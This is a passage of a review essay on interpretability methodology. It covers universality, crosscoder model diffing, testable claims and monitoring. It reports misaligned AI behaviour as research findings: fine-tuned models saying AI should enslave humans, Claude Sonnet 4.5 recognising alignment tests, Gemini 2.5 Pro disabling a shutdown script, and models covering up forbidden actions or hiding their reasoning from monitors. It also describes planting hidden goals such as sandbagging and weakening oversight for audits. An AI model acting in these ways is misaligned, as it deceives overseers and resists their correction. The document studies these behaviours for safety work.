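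Barez and colleagues consider weak universality the better supported form, citing attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. Separate studies of Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku found the intermediate "Texas" step in each model, which fits this view. The two studies establish only that the models match in function on the question about Dallas, because they used different tools and did not compare position, development or the steps in between.

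### Whether interpretability needs general laws

Trott defends the search for general findings against two objections. The first is that interpretability is about individual models. On this view, an auditor has to judge the model that a company is about to release, and results from a model trained with another seed are irrelevant. Trott answers that researchers in the field mostly aim at general findings, and that their work would be far less tractable without them. The second objection is that automated tools will soon analyse every new model from scratch. Trott thinks a theory of generalisation would still be useful, since people would need concepts to describe how thousands of analysed models resemble one another.

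Even an audit of a single model depends on findings from other models. This is a better reply than appealing to what researchers aim for, since they could be aiming at the wrong thing. Anyone who uses the success rates from *AuditBench* to interpret a clean audit of a model other than Llama 3.3 70B assumes that the tools work about as well on that model. The failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 is a reason to check that assumption. Auditors need some evidence that their method works on the model they are auditing, even if they don't need circuits to be universal.

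### What changed between two versions of one model

Developers often train an existing model further, which is called fine-tuning. Because the two versions have a common origin, their neurons and directions mostly still correspond, so researchers can ask what the extra training added. This question is narrower than how the whole model works, and it is often more useful when a new version behaves badly.

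Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a tool for it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry has a single strength $f_i(x)$ on a given input but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{A} \approx b^{A} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{A}, \qquad h^{B} \approx b^{B} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{B}.$$

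If $d_i^{A}$ and $d_i^{B}$ have similar lengths, both models have the feature. If $d_i^{A}$ has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to exist only in model $B$, so fine-tuning may have introduced it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of these apparently new features are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. Training penalises $f_i$ multiplied by the lengths of both directions, so a direction survives only if it reduces the error by enough to pay for itself. Take a simplified case in which a feature is active with strength 1 and really contributes a length $s$ to one model's activations. The crosscoder picks the length $n$ that minimises

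$$(s-n)^2 + \lambda n, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \max\!\big(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, a feature that contributes 1.0 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 0.7. If the same feature contributed 0.25 in the original, its length there is zero, so it looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it. Another artefact occurs when the crosscoder uses one entry for a concept in the fine-tuned model but reconstructs the same concept in the original from several other entries.

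The researchers developed a check that measures how much each supposedly new feature would help rebuild the original model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries, which largely avoided the problem. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, this left a smaller set of features that really were specific to the chat model, including some for false information and for different reasons to refuse a request.

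### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Such comparisons became urgent in 2025, when Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. In a control, the requests said that the insecure code was for a security class. Training on the same code then didn't produce the misalignment, so the first model had apparently learned something from the implied intention as well as from the code.

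OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and also by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. They then ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. One feature that stood out responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

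Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced them. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code also brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score back to zero. The steering results are good evidence that the feature mediates much of the misaligned behaviour, but the researchers found that other persona features, including one related to sarcasm, also contributed.

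In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the behaviour in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some with only half a billion weights, by fine-tuning them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned and 99 percent were coherent, so fine-tuning had not merely broken the models.

The evidence that the mechanism carries over is weaker. In a companion study, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B and deleted it from others. This greatly reduced misaligned answers, even in versions fine-tuned on different data. But all these versions started from the same weights, so they are much more likely to share a direction than two separately trained models.

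Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) extends the pattern to two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, computing directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination separately in each. The size of a model's shift along a direction during fine-tuning correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly it then showed the trait. In Trott's terms, GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama correspond functionally, because each has a direction related to character that tracks or controls the change. The studies don't establish that these directions encode the same concept, arise in the same way, or act through the same later parts of the network. A developer can reasonably expect to find such a direction in a new model, but has to locate and test it there.

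## How to state a claim that can be tested and used

Anyone who looks for a persona direction in a new model has to decide beforehand what would count as finding one. Every claim about a whole network needs a criterion set in advance in the same way. Almost no experiment could refute "The model represents honesty", because the sentence doesn't specify the model, what counts as honesty or how well the representation has to work.

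### The parts of a testable claim

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly asks them to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to score its errors. Someone who has to act on the result also needs to know which decision it bears on and how much error is acceptable for that decision.

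A claim that meets all these demands has eight parts. The table shows them for an invented case in which a company wants to flag dishonest answers from its customer-service model for staff to check.

| Part | What it settles | Entry for "the model represents honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which network, and which part of it | Layer 30 of one released version, read by a linear probe that nobody adjusts afterwards |
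| Behaviour and measure | What the network does, and the number that tracks it | Answers that contradict the documents the model was given; the share of them that the probe flags |
| Scope | Which inputs count | English conversations about billing, with no user trying to fool the probe |
| Type of evidence | Association, intervention or counterfactual | Association, since nobody changes the activations |
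| Baseline | What the result has to beat | A classifier that reads only the conversation; asking the model whether it told the truth |
| Tolerance | How much error is acceptable | At least 80 percent of dishonest answers flagged, and at most 1 percent of honest ones |
| Refuting result | What would make the claim false | Missing either limit on new conversations, or doing no better than a baseline |
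| Decision | What someone will do with the answer | Staff read the flagged answers instead of a random sample |

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. Suppose the model gives 100,000 answers a day and 500 of them are dishonest. A probe that just meets both limits flags 400 of these and 995 honest answers. Staff who read 1,395 answers chosen at random would find about seven dishonest ones, so the probe helps them greatly. But if the company automatically blocked every flagged answer, about 71 percent of the blocked answers would be honest, and the same probe would be a poor choice.

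A good test uses a sentence that is a lie in one conversation and an honest mistake in another. Suppose customers have 14 days to return a product, but the model tells them they have 30. In some test conversations, the model's documents give the right figure, but its instructions emphasize closing the sale. In others, the documents wrongly give 30 days and the model repeats it in good faith. The probe should flag only the first kind. If it flags both at similar rates, it is reacting to the content of the answer, and the claim is false.

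The test also needs enough lies. Catching 18 out of 20 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 99 percent for the true rate, so it doesn't establish the 80 percent in the claim. Catching 180 out of 200 narrows the interval to 85 to 94 percent, which is enough to establish it.

The rewritten claim omits the word "represents", which the company doesn't need. Even a successful probe might detect only a mismatch between the documents and the answer, rather than a general notion of honesty. That would matter to someone who wanted to detect lies in other settings or steer the model to be more honest. Steering would require a claim about an intervention, with different tests.

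### "We understand 90 percent of this network"

The neuron audits of Qwen3-32B show how many choices such a percentage conceals. Cammarata advises against optimising the figure or holding on to it too tightly, and kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without a rough number. A testable version, which borrows the substitution test from Goodfire's later study, could read as follows:

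> For at least 85 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a one-sentence description can be used to predict strong activations on ordinary web text. For each of these poles, replacing the real activations with the predicted ones repairs at least half of the damage from removing the pole.

To test this claim, researchers could draw 400 poles at random, write their descriptions from one set of texts, and score the descriptions on another. If only 320 poles pass, the true share is very probably below 85 percent, which would make the claim false. As a baseline, researchers could swap descriptions between neurons in the same layer. If many of the swapped descriptions also pass, the test is too easy for the original result to mean much.

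The claim could inform whether auditors may search the descriptions for a topic instead of inspecting activations by hand. It wouldn't justify assuming that the descriptions cover everything important. For that, auditors would also need to test what happens when they replace the activations of all the described poles with the predicted values at once, because small errors in many neurons could combine into a large one.

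### "The model has no hidden goal"

As it stands, no experiment can establish this sentence, because it includes goals that nobody has thought of. A developer can list the goals that would matter most, such as hiding abilities during tests, weakening oversight or favouring the developer's business, and claim something about the search:

> The auditors found no goals of the listed kinds in this version of the model, using a blind audit that catches at least 80 percent of such goals when they are planted.

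The developer would train 30 copies of the model to each have one of the listed goals, and 30 more to have harmless quirks. Auditors would examine all 60 and the real model without knowing which was which. Comparing their results with those of a second team that could only chat with the models would show what access to the internals added. This is a lot of work, but *AuditBench* already involved a similar number of altered models.

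The claim can fail in two ways. If the auditors find a listed goal in the real model and others confirm it, the model is unsafe to release as it is. If they catch only 15 of the 30 planted goals, the real model may be sound, but the claim is false and finding nothing in that model is much weaker evidence that it is sound. If they catch all 30, their true detection rate for goals like these is very probably above 90 percent, by the same arithmetic as for a run of clean tests. The harmless copies show how often the auditors raise false alarms, which the developer needs to know before delaying a release over an alarm. These results don't cover goals outside the list, or goals that arise in ordinary training and leave fainter traces than planted ones.

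### What a narrow claim leaves out

Each of these rewritten claims is narrower than the original, which makes it testable because the tester can sample the whole of its scope and can't explain away a bad result by redefining a word. But the people who rely on the model may use it outside that scope. Suppose a claim limits errors to 1 percent in billing conversations, and these make up 60 percent of the traffic. If nothing is known about the other 40 percent, the overall error rate could be anything up to

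$$0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.406,$$

or about 41 percent. That worst case is unlikely, but the claim does nothing to rule it out.

A small change can put a model outside the scope of a claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature for refusal that a sparse autoencoder learned from chat-formatted conversations and that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The claim "This feature tracks refusal in chats" was sound, but of little use to someone who runs the same model outside the chat format.

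Researchers therefore do better to set a claim's scope by its intended use and then look for a test than to claim whatever the available test covers. When the use is wider than any feasible test, they can state the assumption that connects the two, for example that dishonest answers about deliveries look the same inside the model as dishonest answers about billing. Others can then check that assumption separately.

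### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Researchers can also start from the decision and choose the method that serves it best, whether or not it explains the network. Google DeepMind's team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, after being disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. They recommend choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for AI as capable as humans, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. A proxy task is good only if success on it would change the researcher's mind about that progress. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when these fail.

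Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

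The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance didn't need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, though the behavior could look like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This result counts against a strong preference for staying on, but doesn't rule out a weak one, since a model with a weak preference might also comply with a firmer instruction.

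Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind give several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still looks out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and models now work through long chains of reasoning and tool use. Networks also compensate for damage, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The researchers want people to judge such work by its results on tasks, as they would any other method, rather than by how closely it approximates the network, but they don't want it to stop.

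### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The team had learned this from its own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress mainly by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be for the tool to be useful. The team then made a testable prediction. If autoencoder features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can pick up accidental patterns across all the activations.

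In work published in March 2025, the team tested this prediction on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The prediction was mostly wrong, and ordinary linear probes did better on unfamiliar data. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also gave poor results. The team moved its effort elsewhere, though it still considers autoencoders good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting labelled examples instead.

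In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench, a broader comparison using two versions of Gemma 2. They tested methods for detecting whether a text involves a given concept and for steering the model to bring the concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Simple methods, such as taking the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Many of the other methods had labelled examples of each concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels. But someone choosing a tool for a known concept can usually get examples.

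Later in 2025 Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that much of the failure of sparse autoencoders at steering came from the choice of features. The features that respond most clearly to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled data. AxBench had therefore established that features chosen by their labels steer badly, which is narrower than the claim that sparse autoencoders are bad for steering. The improvement doesn't help with detection, which the DeepMind team's negative result also concerned.

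### Whether success on a proxy carries over

If two explanations both account for a method's success on a proxy task, but only one predicts success in the intended use, the proxy result can't help anyone choose between them. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is an example. Subtracting the direction may have stopped the model from recognising tests, in which case the 8 percent indicates how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. Or the subtraction may have made the model less careful in general, in which case the figure partly measures a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. One check would be to subtract the same direction in situations with no sign of a test. If the first explanation is right, behaviour there should hardly change, because there is no recognition to remove.

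Joshi and colleagues offer causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach, for working out when success on a proxy should generalise. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, which explanations a study rules out depends on which experiments the researchers tried.

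A method needs more theory behind it when the conditions of use differ more from the conditions it was tested in. A company that tests a probe on last month's conversations and uses it on this month's needs little theory, because it can keep checking the results. Nobody can test a method today on future models that are much better at deception, so trust in it there has to rest partly on an explanation of why it works. That explanation is weak until serious alternatives have been ruled out. The DeepMind team recognises a related danger, that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

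*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. Internal methods have overheads that purely behavioural ones don't, yet must beat them on the same metrics, so work is selected for its scores rather than for how well it explains the model. The post says that natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, fail on both performance and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a statement and the text may be invented. The worry about invention is justified, but the claim about performance is too strong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that AI agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without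 seeing its training data.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, supporters of this approach hope that knowing a model's algorithm would let people predict what the model will do in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. The entry names Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey among those who pursue this. A correct account of the whole computation would address the weakness of proxies because it would apply to situations that no proxy resembles.

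The practical objection to seeking an understanding of a whole network is that nobody has come close for a large model. Cammarata thinks the prospects have improved. If a network's own neurons are readable, researchers don't have to train a second model to untangle it, and they can have AI agents run many experiments on the network itself. He says the retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This is his own judgment of one image classifier, which he retrained himself. An outside team could test the claim by asking him to predict the effects of changes he hasn't tried.

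The DeepMind team accepts that basic research may occasionally produce very large benefits and wants part of the field to continue it. It argues that too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to enter the field will probably do more good by working on practical problems. People can agree with this and still think it would be a mistake for everyone to work on them.

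### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced a similar shift. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't state and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

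One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing number of incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

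The two priorities, investigation and monitoring, require different kinds of claim. An investigation concerns one run that has already happened, so researchers can replay it with changes, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident. A monitor has to work on every conversation after release, so its users need to know how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms. It is most valuable when the model writes nothing revealing, but researchers can't check it against the transcript in those cases. They will have to rely largely on planted cases, in which they know what the model is concealing.

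### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed more broadly that interpretability become part of evaluation, because test scores can't distinguish sound reasoning from shortcuts. They want to use it to repair known faults, detect bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and predict failures. They argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive for this to work.

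They illustrate the second use with a translation. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes "El doctor". Suppose that a neuron causes the masculine form, and that every doctor in the available text is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Repeating the experiment on similar text can't show which. Researchers need sentences about women who are doctors and men who are teachers, and a finding is reproducible in the sense of Lee and colleagues only if it also holds for these sentences.

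There is little evidence that interpretability can already do this. As evidence for repairs, Lee and colleagues cite networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then use them to reach an answer. Performance on knee X-rays improved significantly when experts could correct the model. But experts must choose new concepts for most tasks, and the network must be built around them from the start. In ordinary language models, interventions on features are often neither specific nor consistent. The proposal is therefore best read as a standard that interpretability should meet before anyone uses it to approve a model. It would be more useful with numerical limits, because a falsifiable claim can still allow far too many errors.

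### Preregistration, benchmarks and held-out predictions

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions preregistration among the reforms that psychology and the social sciences adopted after many published findings turned out to be false positives. Interpretability researchers have so far adopted parts of the practice. Mahale set thresholds for agreement in advance, and so did Joshi's team. Such thresholds make a disappointing result harder to reinterpret, but no one seems to have published a trial of whether preregistration reduces false claims in this field. Researchers who are exploring a model can't state their hypothesis in advance, though they can preregister a test of whatever they find.

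Shared benchmarks have had clearer effects. *AxBench* exposed a weakness that separate studies with their own scores had missed, and the reply to it produced a better way to choose features. *AuditBench* showed that a tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. But benchmarks can mislead when researchers tune their methods to them, so a method that scores well still needs to be tested on material not used to develop it.

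Held-out predictions provide that check, and several have already changed how people interpret a result. For instance, testing on new names showed that the match Sutter and colleagues had obtained with a large random network was spurious. The prediction about sparse autoencoder probes had the largest practical effect. When it failed, the DeepMind team gave the method a lower priority.
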